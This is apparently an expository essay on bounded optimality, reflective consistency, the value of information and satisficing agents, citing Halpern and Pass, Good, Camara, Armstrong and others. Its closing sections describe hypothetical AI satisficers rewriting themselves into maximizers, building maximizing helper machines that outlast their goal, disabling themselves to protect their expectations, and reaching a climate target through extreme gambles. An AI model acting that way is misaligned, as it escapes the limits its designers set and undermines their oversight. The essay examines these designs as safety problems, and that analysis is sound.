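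Even the best program may sometimes replace its code with something worse, because it may use a quick review when a careful one would take too long. The program's value already includes these mistakes, just as the value of a good heuristic includes the cases where it fails.

An agent might also reconsider halfway through a computation. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies agents that choose a program at the start, lose utility for its complexity, and may switch programs at any state the program reaches. Suppose that switching at one state never changes the complexity of runs that avoid it, as when complexity is just running time. Then the best program at the start remains the best at every state it has some chance of reaching. If switching at one of those states helped, a program with the switch built in would have been better at the start, because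 its other runs would be unchanged.

A penalty for program size can break this agreement. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A small program earns 2 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, for an average of 3. A larger program earns 3 and 4, minus a penalty of 0.75 on either input, for an average of 2.75. The agent should therefore start with the small program, but once it sees a 0, it would get 2.25 by switching and only 2 by staying. The larger program was worse at the start because its penalty also applied on input 1, where it earns no more than the small one. Halpern and Pass suggest treating a program's set of states as hardware, which an agent cannot acquire in the middle of a computation. If the agent can only change how it uses the states it has, this conflict does not arise.

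A program that is optimal at the start also may not be optimal in situations that the designer considered impossible. Halpern and Pass describe an agent that receives a payoff of 1 for repeating its input, which is certain to be 0. If extra code carries no penalty, a program that reads the input and always answers 0 is optimal. But if the input did turn out to be 1, the agent would do better with a program that answers 1.

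### Better programs from outside

A bounded-optimal program may still have good reason to accept code it couldn't have written. Suppose a mail sorter has room for one network and will work in an office that handles either only printed addresses or only handwritten ones, with equal probability. A general network sorts 80% of either kind correctly. A specialist sorts 95% of its own kind and 50% of the other, for an average of 72.5%. The general network is the better choice at the start. After a week of printed addresses, the sorter should accept a print specialist if a technician offers one.

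The sorter could not have planned this switch alone, because it had no room for the specialist's code. If the designer had expected the technician's offer, a program that accepted it at the right time would have had a higher value than one that refused. So accepting the offer is consistent with judging programs by bounded optimality, even though the sorter gives up a program that was optimal when installed.

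An agent also needs a way to tell a good offer from a bad one. Orseau and Ring mention a possible protocol for the Gödel machine, a proposed design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Outsiders could submit new code with a proof that it has a higher expected value, and the machine could adopt the code after checking the proof. Checking takes time and memory too, so an agent with little of either may do better to reject most offers without reading them.

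Even without new information, a bounded-optimal program need not rank itself above a replacement. If running r₁ and then r₂ has the same value as running r₂ alone, either option is acceptable. Bounded optimality is therefore reflectively consistent at the start, but a program that meets this standard may accept several different successors.

### Who chooses the environments, and who finds the program?

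The guarantee depends on the designer's probabilities. Suppose the designer expects deadlines to be spread evenly over ten seconds and installs r₁ followed by r₂, but the deadlines are actually spread evenly over twenty seconds. The program averages 0.375, whereas r₃ alone would average 0.455. The installed program is optimal under the designer's assumptions, and it will never correct itself because it does not record deadlines.

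A program that learns can correct some of these errors, provided the designer gives enough weight to environments where learning helps. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent whose program is too small will have to plan over shorter periods and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete" instead of settling into one stable design.

Orseau and Ring suggest a much broader distribution, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer could simulate and more weight to simpler ones. The designer no longer has to pick a short list of environments, but has no algorithm for calculating a program's exact value. The best program would still be an ordinary program that runs within its limits. Orseau and Ring also allow the designer to adjust the weights using knowledge of the actual world, so the distribution again depends partly on the designer's judgement.

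Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but points out that designers can seldom reach it. Das gives the example of an agent that makes 100 predictions, earns 1 for each correct one, and learns the right answer after each attempt. Full Bayesian updating takes too much computation, and no standard learning method is clearly best across all domains. A further difficulty is that the best program for a whole set of jobs may be worse at each job than a program built for that job alone.

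Bounded optimality moves the burden of rationality from the agent to its designer, as Das puts it. This helps somewhat, because the designer can do the hard work once instead of leaving the agent to repeat it before every decision. But the designer is bounded too, and must at some point stop looking for better programs.

Das proposes that designers use the best program known for the expected problems and test it in conditions as realistic as possible. For managing money, that would be the program they would trust with their own finances. Designers can follow this advice, but the resulting program may fail the self-evaluation test. The argument against rewriting depends on comparing a program with everything the machine could run, whereas the best known program has beaten only the alternatives someone has tried, so it might well discover a better one.

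### A standard for the designer or for the agent?

The program that runs r₁ and then r₂ has no beliefs about deadlines and no copy of the utility function. The designer can say that a rewrite would not improve the program, but the program cannot make that judgment. *Bounded optimality*, a short note on Horvitz's website, likewise describes the calculation as one made at design time. The self-evaluation tests properly apply only to programs that can compare themselves with alternatives.

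*Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly objects that Orseau and Ring's approach defines intelligence in terms of an extremely intelligent designer who looks at the world from outside and chooses which agent to put in it. A real agent is part of the world and cannot step outside it "to think about how to think". Orseau and Ring would accept part of this, since they say that only those who write the initial program exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

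An agent can still use the standard in a limited way by generating a few candidate programs, testing them on problems like those it expects, and keeping the one with the best average after counting the computation used in testing. This method does not tell the agent which candidates to try or how many. Halpern and Pass leave out similar work because their agents know how much computation each program uses without having to work it out. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) includes more of this work by comparing whole courses of action and counting the computation an agent uses to decide which programs and data to build and keep.

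### When the limits can change

Cognitive scientists use bounded optimality to explain minds that already exist. Under the name *resource-rational analysis*, they ask which way of thinking would serve a person best given the limits of a human brain. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) recommend describing the problem a person faces somewhat separately from the resources available to solve it. Lieder (2020) defines the resource-rational heuristic for a brain as the one, among those the brain can execute, that maximizes

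E[u(result)] − E[cost]

where u is the person's utility and the cost is that of the resources the heuristic uses. In a recent application, *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models people as searching for short programs that reproduce a sequence, with limits on how complex a program they can retain and how much they can search.

Many mental processes could produce the same behaviour. *Resource-rational analysis* proposes narrowing the candidates by combining rational principles with cognitive limits. This works best if researchers have independent evidence about the limits, because a researcher who chooses them after seeing the behaviour can make almost any habit look optimal.

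The limits may also need explaining. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, ask why a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel can't follow two conversations at once. Possibly it's because both conversations need the same language system. Separate systems would avoid interference between them, but sharing one makes learning faster, and most people need to learn a language more than they need to follow two conversations. The limit could then result from a good trade-off in how the brain developed.

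Musslick and Masís also argue that people can change some of their limits. Practice can separate the brain's representations of two tasks and make it easier to do both at once. Grouping visual features lets people hold more in working memory, though they recall it less precisely. If Bₜ stands for a mind's limits at time t and cₜ for the mental operations it performs then, its next limits are

Bₜ₊₁ = L(cₜ, Bₜ, E)

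where L here describes how learning in environment E changes the limits. An agent now has to weigh its present performance against what it will be able to do later. Suppose a machine with a five-second deadline earns 0.5 per task from r₂, and that giving up 100 tasks to practise would speed up r₃ enough to meet the deadline. Practice costs 50 in total and then gains 0.2 on each task, so it pays only if more than 250 tasks remain afterwards.

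Whether this goes beyond Russell and Subramanian's definition depends on what counts as the machine. If the machine is a brain's neurons and the program includes the strengths of their connections, then learning the piano changes the program, and the original definition already covers it. If those strengths are part of the machine, the definition treats as fixed something the agent can change. An AI system that can move to a faster computer raises the same problem more clearly. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that a model which ties an agent to one architecture cannot describe such a system. Orseau and Ring's version can, because the environment runs the agent's program and the agent's actions can change the physical device it runs on. In their version, the designer chooses only the initial program,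 up to a maximum length, and has to judge it by everything that it and its successors do, on whatever machines they run on.

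## Will later choices match the policy the agent would pick now?

The argument that a bounded-optimal program has no reason to rewrite itself depends on scoring programs by their average utility. An agent that uses another kind of score can choose a policy and later want to abandon it, even if the policy allowed for everything the agent has learned since.

Economists usually trace the problem to Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which considers a person deciding how to spread spending over time. A person whose discount rate is not constant, as in hyperbolic discounting, will generally depart from their own plan later. Strotz described two responses: the person can make a commitment that removes the later choice, or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Commitment is usually better by the person's present standard, but people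 often have no way to enforce it. An agent that can edit its own program can enforce a commitment by removing the later choice from the program.

### An agent that ranks gambles by their median

The conflict can arise without impatience. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by their median payoff. With probability 0.4 it gets 0. Otherwise it chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

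| Plan | Payoffs seen from the start | Median | Payoffs seen at the choice | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 1 | 0 (40%), 1 (60%) | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 |
| Take the gamble | 0 (64%), 5 (36%) | 0 | 0 (40%), 5 (60%) | 5 |

At the start, the agent wants to take the sure 1, but if it reaches the choice, it will gamble. It therefore has a reason to bind itself to the sure 1 in advance. It would even pay a fee of 0.9, deducted from whatever it receives, because binding would still raise its median payoff from 0 to 0.1, although its average payoff would fall from 1.8 to −0.3.

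An expected-utility maximizer has no such conflict. For this agent, the value of either plan at the start is

0.4 · U(0) + 0.6 · EU(option)

The first term is the same for both plans, so the plan that includes the option with the higher expected utility at the choice is also the better plan at the start. This holds for any utility function and any chance above zero of reaching the choice. If utility equals payoff, the gamble has an expected utility of 3 at the choice, compared with 1 for the alternative, and the corresponding values at the start are 1.8 and 0.6.

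The median agent could end the conflict without becoming an expected-utility maximizer by installing the rule "carry out the plan that had the highest median at the start". A designer who cared about medians would also choose this rule. The drawback is that the agent's choices then depend on risks that are already over. After escaping a 40% chance of getting nothing, the agent takes the sure 1, though it would take the gamble if it faced the same two options without that history.

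Another repair is to work backwards and replace each later gamble with its median. The later gamble then counts as 5, so the agent treats the plan to gamble as a 60% chance of 5. That also has a median of 5, so the agent prefers gambling at both times. But this agent values a 36% chance of 5 at 5 when it comes in two stages and at 0 when it comes in one.

### Why the median rule is not simply careless

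The median is a special case of a family of rules that Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derives from five axioms about preference. The agent has a number τ between 0 and 1 and ranks each act f by

Q(f) = the smallest z such that P(U(f) ≤ z) ≥ τ

A value of 1/2 gives the median. These rules require only a ranking of outcomes, not a measure of how much better one is than another, so they can be used for outcomes such as exam grades from A to F. A few extreme payoffs also have little effect on them. Rostek cites a result by the economist Chris Chambers that quantile rules are essentially the only ones that depend solely on the ranking of outcomes and always satisfy a basic dominance requirement.

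The first axiom requires a consistent ranking of acts. Under Rostek's central axiom, each act has a "pivotal" event, whose outcome the agent treats as typical. Changing the act's other outcomes doesn't affect its ranking as long as those better than the typical one stay better and those worse stay worse. The agent still behaves as though it had ordinary probabilities, and for τ strictly between 0 and 1, its choices determine them uniquely.

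The pivotal event also explains why the agent changes its mind. Before the agent knows whether it will reach the choice, the plan to gamble has a 64% chance of a payoff of 0, so the typical outcome is 0. Reaching the choice rules out the cases that account for 40 of those 64 percentage points, and the typical outcome becomes 5. Rostek's axioms govern preferences at one time, so the agent can satisfy all of them both before and after it changes its mind.

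The extreme members of the family avoid an outright reversal. An agent with τ = 0 looks only at the worst possible outcome. Adding the same possibilities to two options can make their worst outcomes equal, but it can't reverse which option's worst outcome is better. This agent is more consistent over time than the median agent, but as Rostek remarks, it would never invest or drive a car.

### Free information

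The two kinds of agent also differ when they are offered information. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximizer never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

Suppose the possible states of the world are Kᵢ, the available acts are A, and an observation will have one of the results eₖ. Define

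g(k, A) = Σᵢ P(eₖ | Kᵢ) · P(Kᵢ) · U(A, Kᵢ)

This is the part of act A's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is eₖ. An agent that chooses without looking gets the largest total any single act can offer:

max_A Σₖ g(k, A)

An agent that looks first can choose a different act after each result. By Bayes' theorem, g(k, A) is the expected utility of A after result eₖ, multiplied by the probability of eₖ. So the agent picks the act with the highest g(k, A) each time, and its expected utility beforehand is

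Σₖ max_A g(k, A)

Let A* be the best act without looking. For every result k, the highest g(k, A) is at least g(k, A*). Adding these inequalities over all results proves the theorem. Looking is strictly better if some possible result would make another act better than A*. For example, an agent with utility equal to payoff expects 3 from the gamble. If it can first find out whether the gamble will win, it expects 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

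The median agent sometimes refuses such offers. Suppose it must name its option before it knows whether the 40% event has happened, but it may ask to find out first. If it doesn't ask, it names the sure 1 and has a median of 1. If it asks and learns that the event hasn't happened, it will gamble. Its median before asking is therefore 0 if it plans to ask, so it prefers not to.

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that any agent that violates the independence condition will refuse free information in some situations. Independence requires an agent that prefers gamble B to gamble A to also prefer "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C". An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its ranking of gambles is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies independence. So an agent that meets the first three conditions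 and never refuses free information must maximize expected utility.

Two assumptions limit what this proves. Sobel (1989) points out in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* that the argument concerns agents that multiply out the probabilities of compound gambles, which the agent that works backwards through medians does not do. Wakker also assumes that the agent cannot fix its later choice in advance, but an agent that can rewrite itself can. It can choose among all policies for using the information, including ignoring it, so the offer can't lower the median it expects. The refusal therefore counts against applying the median rule afresh at every step, but much less against using medians to choose a whole policy.

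### When knowing more does harm

Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change the thing being tested. This fails in Skyrms's example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. In Skyrms's other examples, someone who expects a captor to scramble their beliefs, or who knows they will deliberately pick the worst act, may do better without the evidence.

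Maximizing expected utility is not always enough either. Evidential decision theory values an act by the outcomes the agent should expect if it performs the act, whether or not the act causes them. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains $1,000,000. Suppose the agent can look inside first, and the predictor is right 90% of the time even for people who look. Once the agent has looked, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Before looking, the agent values that policy at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, compared with $900,000 for not looking and taking one box, so it refuses to look. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for causal decision theory.

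More generally, the agent needs to trust its later beliefs. Skyrms states the requirement as

P(q | later probabilities are p*) = p*(q)

In other words, the agent's probability for q, conditional on its later giving q a probability of 80%, must also be 80%. Ulysses fails this condition before he hears the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he doesn't regard that conviction as evidence about the rocks, so he has himself tied to the mast. The median agent also binds itself, even though it trusts its later beliefs completely, because it will rank the same gambles differently than it does now.

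### Does the theorem cover thinking?

Thinking often takes little or no effort, but it reveals only what already followed from the agent's beliefs. As in the factoring example, the standard theory assigns the result of a calculation probability 1 before the agent performs it. The sum in Good's proof then has a single term, and the two sides are equal. On this reading, the theorem covers thinking but implies that thinking has no value.

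In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking objected that a person can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. He wanted to treat a proposition as possible unless the person knows it to be false. In the same year, Leonard Savage asked whether the theory could drop its demand for logical consistency, but he was "inclined to believe" that this would "entail paradox".

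*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) uses a variant of the mystery-prize example. An agent can take either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th decimal digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the agent thinks all ten digits are equally likely, the box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to it. If it could calculate the digit before choosing, it would expect 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190, so the calculation is worth $10. Good's proof applies unchanged, provided the agent's list of possible states includes some in which √2 has the wrong digits.

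Lipman calls these *impossible worlds*, following earlier philosophers, and warns against adding all of them. The agent would then need sensible preferences even after learning a contradiction, such as that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a. Lipman instead starts from the agent's choices. If the agent prefers $100 to the box, this shows that it thinks the box may be empty, so the theorist adds a world in which it is. This method does not use preferences after learning contradictory information.

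Skyrms reaches a similar conclusion without describing the worlds. The theorem extends to pure thinking if the agent is uncertain where its thinking will lead and satisfies the trust condition. An agent that expects to talk itself into a purchase, however the arguments turn out, does not satisfy that condition. Skyrms also warns against using the theorem one step at a time, because an agent that always had free information available and always took it before deciding would never act. The proof compares choosing now with getting the information and then choosing, so it does not support a policy that never reaches a choice.

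### Charging for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) also studies an agent that chooses a program and loses utility for the program's complexity. The agent can be uncertain about the world, the program's output and its running time. In the paper's first example, the agent gets $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. A program that tries a quick test and passes if the test is inconclusive may be better than one that always finds the right answer.

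This approach can assign value to information that is worthless under the standard theory. Halpern and colleagues describe a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The agent would learn nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits, so by the usual calculation it should pay nothing for them. But suppose the agent has time to try a million combinations. Without the digits, its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth 91 cents. With them, only about a million combinations remain, so its chance is 95% and the attempt is worth about $954,000.

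When absorbing evidence takes effort, a sensible agent will also leave some of it unread. Two people reading the evidence in a trial might each stop when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way. One starts with odds of 3 to 1 for guilt, the other with even odds, and each item of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 3. The first item points to guilt and the next three to innocence. The first person reaches 9 to 1 for guilt after one item and stops. The second reads all four and ends at 9 to 1 for innocence. If reading takes enough effort to justify those stopping points, both have followed the policy they would have chosen at the start. Halpern and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why first impressions matter so much and why people's beliefs can move further apart after they receive the same evidence.

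Good's theorem applies only to free information, so it doesn't show that either person is irrational. Whether they would later want to switch policies depends on how complexity affects their utility. Halpern and Pass's work on sequential choice showed that the original program remains optimal if running time is penalized, but may not if program size is penalized.

With several agents, there may be no policies for them to settle on. Halpern and Pass (2014) note in *Algorithmic Rationality* that games in which computation reduces a player's utility need not have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would change alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if playing at random takes slightly more effort than always playing the same move, nobody has a reason to randomize, but the opponent can beat any fixed move.

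### Which expected-utility choices can an agent compute?

An expected-utility maximizer has consistent plans and welcomes free information, but a bounded agent may be unable to maximize expected utility. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which utility functions such an agent can maximize in expectation. The agent faces many decisions at once, such as what to do with each of n assets, and the payoffs may be correlated. Camara calls its choices rational if they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if the time they take grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the options' description.

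With two options for each of 30 assets, there are over a billion combinations but only 60 options to describe. An agent can avoid searching the combinations if its utility is a sum of separate terms, u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), because it can then make each decision separately. Camara proves that when the decisions are interchangeable, this is the only case in which exact maximization is tractable, assuming P ≠ NP. For exact maximization to be tractable, an investor who cares about total income would therefore have to be indifferent to risk.

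The proof uses a known hard problem, MAX 2-SAT, which asks for the true or false setting of each variable that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Each clause has the form "v₁ or not v₂". Suppose utility is the largest of the n payoffs. Camara assigns each variable a decision with two options, "true" and "false", and each clause an equally likely scenario. An option has a payoff of 1 in the scenarios whose clauses it satisfies and 0 in the others. Expected utility is then the share of clauses satisfied, so an agent that could always maximize it quickly could also solve MAX 2-SAT quickly. The full proof extends this to every utility function that treats the decisions alike but isn't a sum of separate terms.

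Without interchangeability, the agent can account for some interactions among decisions. A consumer can plan purchases of sunscreen and winter coats separately for each place they might live, and then choose where to live. Camara proves that such methods remain tractable only if the interactions are sparse enough, in a precise sense.

### Doing better by looking irrational

Suppose the agent's real objective is the square root of total income, which is not a sum of separate terms. The agent can be exactly rational about a simpler utility function or pursue its real objective approximately. Camara proves that the approximate method can be far better. As the number of decisions grows, the share of the best possible payoff that any rational and tractable method guarantees falls towards zero, while a simple *greedy* method always gets at least half. With the greedy method, the agent makes decisions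 in order, taking into account those already made and assuming that all later ones will bring in no income.

The options in Camara's proof also make a good example. There are 98 assets and 100 equally likely scenarios. For each asset, the agent can choose a payoff of 1 in that asset's own scenario, or a payoff of 1 in both of the last two scenarios. An agent that considers each asset alone prefers the second option, since it pays twice as often. But all the income then arrives in the same two scenarios, so the expected square root of income is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. The greedy agent picks the second option for the first asset. Picking it again would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while an asset's own scenario adds 0.01. The agent therefore spreads the other 97 payoffs over separate scenarios and gets 0.99, the best possible result.

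The greedy agent has a good reason for its choices, although they look irrational to an observer because no continuous utility function explains all of them. The agent can also run both the greedy method and the rational one, calculate the expected value of each result under its real objective, and take the better result. Camara shows that this combination never does worse than the rational method and still guarantees at least half of the optimum.

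One objection is that proofs of hardness concern the worst cases, which an agent may seldom meet. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, replies with the example of a program that solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year for the rest. An agent can sensibly stop the program after a minute and settle for a choice that may not be the best, but it then no longer maximizes expected utility on every problem. Accepting the objection therefore means loosening the definition of rationality. The hardness results also describe how difficulty grows with the number of decisions, and they don't imply that any particular choice is too hard to compute.

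All of these results depend on unproved assumptions. The result for interchangeable decisions requires P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. The comparison with the greedy method requires a stronger assumption, that such problems stay hard even for a program given a short hint that depends only on the problem's length. The limit on interactions requires a still stronger one, that even much slower programs with such hints would fail. Both stronger assumptions imply P ≠ NP, so proving either would also settle P versus NP, which is still open.

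The greedy agent also can't rely on Good's theorem, because it may not choose the best act after looking at the evidence. Suppose its utility is the larger of two payoffs. It chooses a or b in the first decision and has only one option, c, in the second.

| Scenario | Probability | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Without information, the greedy agent picks a over b because a alone is worth 0.35 and b alone is worth 0.275. Together with c, a gives an expected utility of 0.6. If the agent can first learn whether scenario 3 has occurred, it still picks a if it has. If it hasn't, the agent picks b, which alone is worth 0.55 against 0.5 for a, even though b mostly duplicates c. Its expected utility before it learns the answer is therefore only 0.375.

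The agent can recover the guarantee by remembering its old plan. After it hears that scenario 3 has not occurred, the greedy choice is b, which together with c is worth 0.55. Its earlier choice, a, is worth 1, so the agent compares the two and keeps a. Good's proof requires only that, after each result, the agent do at least as well as it would with the act it would have chosen without looking. An agent that can't find the best act can still meet that condition if it can calculate the expected utility of the two plans it already has.

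## Does a satisficer have a reason to remain one?

An agent that can't find the best option can settle for one that is good enough, but "satisficing" refers to two different ways of doing this. In Simon's version, the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, which saves it from examining the rest. In much writing on AI safety, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, even if a better plan would take no extra effort. An agent that wants as much utility as possible often has good reason to search in Simon's way, but it is harder to find a reason to remain a satisficer of the second kind.

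### How high to aim

Simon thought that chess players look for a move that leads to a clearly won position and stop when they find one. With this method, he cut the 10²⁴ variations in an eight-move search to fewer than 100 in each of two middle-game positions.

The best aspiration level depends on how much each look costs. Suppose the options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each look costs c, and the agent can look as often as it likes. With an aspiration level of R, each look succeeds with probability 1 − R, so the agent needs 1/(1 − R) looks on average. The option it accepts is worth (1 + R)/2 on average, so its expected net value is

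(1 + R)/2 − c/(1 − R)

This is highest when (1 − R)² = 2c, which gives

R = 1 − √(2c)

If c = 0.02, the best level is 0.8. The agent then examines five options on average, which reduces its payoff by 0.10, and accepts one worth about 0.90, for a net value of 0.80. An agent that always examined twenty options and took the best would net only 0.55.

The best aspiration level equals the net value of continuing to search. Simon derives the same condition for the house seller, whose acceptance price each day should equal the expected sale price if the house doesn't sell that day. Calculating this price requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. A seller without that knowledge can start with a high price and adjust it after seeing the offers. In Simon's account, aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An agent that never lowered its level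 from 0.8 would search forever if no option was worth more than 0.75.

An agent that judges the rule by expected utility would keep it, because no other way of searching does better under these assumptions. But it would change the level if the utility lost per look changed. At a loss of 0.0002, the best level is 0.98, and the level approaches 1 as the loss approaches zero. This agent is a maximizer that accounts for the utility lost in searching, and it has no other reason to settle for "good enough".

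### An easy way to reach a threshold

The threshold satisficer does not have this justification for accepting less than the best action. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that a satisficer that can modify itself will tend to give up satisficing. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not, so becoming a maximizer has at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer. If reaching the threshold would take a complicated strategy, a program that can edit its own code may find it easier to turn itself into a maximizer and then let the maximizer work out the strategy.

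The argument assumes that the maximizer can find the best decision without losing much in the search. In the search example, an agent with a threshold of 0.75 should refuse to become a maximizer that examines twenty options, because it would net only 0.55. It could agree to become a maximizer that counts search costs, but it would then search in Simon's way.

A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

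Sally's problem is dynamic inconsistency, as it was for the agent that ranked gambles by their median. She could solve it without becoming a maximizer, either by raising her threshold to 10 if she wins the toss or by installing a rule that covers only this choice. If she followed updateless decision theory, she would choose a whole policy at the start and stick to it, so she would turn down the 9 without any rewrite. Such an agent acts like a maximizer when only the best policy reaches the threshold, but when several do, it can still choose among them as before.

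### Indifference, caps and helpers

Several commenters objected that a satisficer whose present rule already reaches the threshold has no reason to change. They are right, but it has no reason to refuse either, so whether it becomes a maximizer depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it thinks of, it may think of a short edit to its own code before a long plan for making paperclips.

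Others argued that a real satisficer should have a utility function that stops rising at some point. This is a different agent, as a choice between two plans shows. The risky plan has a 90% chance of producing a trillion paperclips and otherwise produces none. The safe plan is certain to produce 20 paperclips.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected utility if only the first 9 count |
|---|---|---|
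| Risky | 900 billion | 8.1 |
| Safe | 20 | 9 |

Suppose a safe plan and a risky plan each have at least 9 expected paperclips, and the risky plan has more. An agent that accepts any plan with at least 9 expected paperclips would accept either. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips prefers the safe plan, so it has a reason not to become an agent that maximizes the number of paperclips, which would take the risky plan.

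But the agent with the capped utility function is still a maximizer, and the cap doesn't limit its effort. *Mild optimization*, an entry on LessWrong, describes an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always raises the chance slightly, the AI will use all the energy it can get.

Another commenter thinks the practical danger is that the satisficer builds a maximizing helper. A machine that gathers as many resources as possible is often a simple way to reach a threshold, and it may keep running after the threshold is reached. Preventing the satisficer from editing its own code would not stop it from building such a machine. Maximizing can also enter in smaller ways, because, as *Mild optimization* points out, at many steps in an agent's reasoning it is as easy to take the highest-ranked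 solution as a random good one.

Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold in future doesn't help much. One reply in the discussion notes that a satisfied agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since no bad news could then lower its expectations.

### Consistent but not stable

Arbital's *Other-izing* classes the threshold satisficer as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because such an agent approves of any successor, satisficing or maximizing, that it expects to reach its threshold θ. So a designer who has shown that a satisficer is safe can't assume that the result still applies after the agent modifies itself.

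The same tolerance makes the agent wasteful. Suppose θ is 0.95, policy X has an expected utility of 0.98 and policy Y has 0. The agent may follow X 97% of the time and Y the other 3%, since the mixture has an expected utility of 0.9506, which is still above θ. Arbital also considers a "meliorizer", which replaces its policy only with a better one. A meliorizer doesn't waste utility this way, but it too may approve of becoming a maximizer.

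Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) disagrees with part of the classification. It says that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximizers. Both verdicts can be right, because a satisficer approves of its own rule only when it expects the rule to reach the threshold. Sally, for example, would approve of keeping her rule with a threshold of 8.5 but not with a threshold of 9.

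### Can "enough" be a final standard?

A satisficer would have a stronger reason to remain one if it ultimately wanted only "enough". Slote defends this possibility for people, though Thorstad rejects his view as too permissive. *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) describes someone at work in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with free snacks in a refrigerator beside the desk. The person would enjoy a snack and is not dieting, busy or worried about dinner, but turns it down because they are fine as they are. In another case, someone granted a wish in a fairy tale asks for enough money to be comfortable, knowing that they could ask for more and be better off.

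Slote goes further than Simon, who held that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will take the best one it knows of. Slote's moderate person knowingly rejects the better option. In reply to an earlier version of the argument, the philosopher Philip Pettit said that someone who wishes for less may fear offending whoever grants the wish, or being corrupted by wealth. They would then be seeking what is best for them on a broader view of their good. Slote accepts that some people have such motives but denies that everyone who asks for less must have them.

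Tucker (2017) draws the distinction with two characters. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because something else matters to her too. If her utility function included that other concern, she could maximize it and still take less of the first good. Suzy is the true satisficer, because she doesn't much care about getting as much as she can, and the good-enough option gives her what she really wants.

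Suzy has no reason to become a maximizer if she already has enough. If she is indifferent to any surplus, she has no reason to refuse either, because a maximizing successor that also gets her enough is as acceptable to her as any other. Slote's moderate person, however, sometimes refuses to go beyond a certain point, and so could object to a successor that always took the snack. An agent therefore has a reason to remain a satisficer only if she objects to plans that yield too much, as well as to plans that yield too little.

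### An upper limit

Armstrong's 2017 post describes a "doubly bounded" satisficer, which aims to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. It generally won't become a maximizer of its original utility function, which might take it above the range, or a minimizer, which might take it below. In a companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong extends the idea to agents that maximize some function f of expected utility. The doubly bounded satisficer is the case where f is 1 inside the range and 0 outside.

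Armstrong offers the design as a curiosity and does not propose building it. The agent can meet its goal by choosing at random, if the average outcome of those choices falls within the range. It can also turn itself into a maximizer of a different function that rewards it for landing inside the range.

Even an exact target for the average can permit extreme behaviour. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) imagine asking an AI to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by average global temperature. The AI could hit the target on average by causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, each with the right probability.

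### Passing an aspiration from step to step

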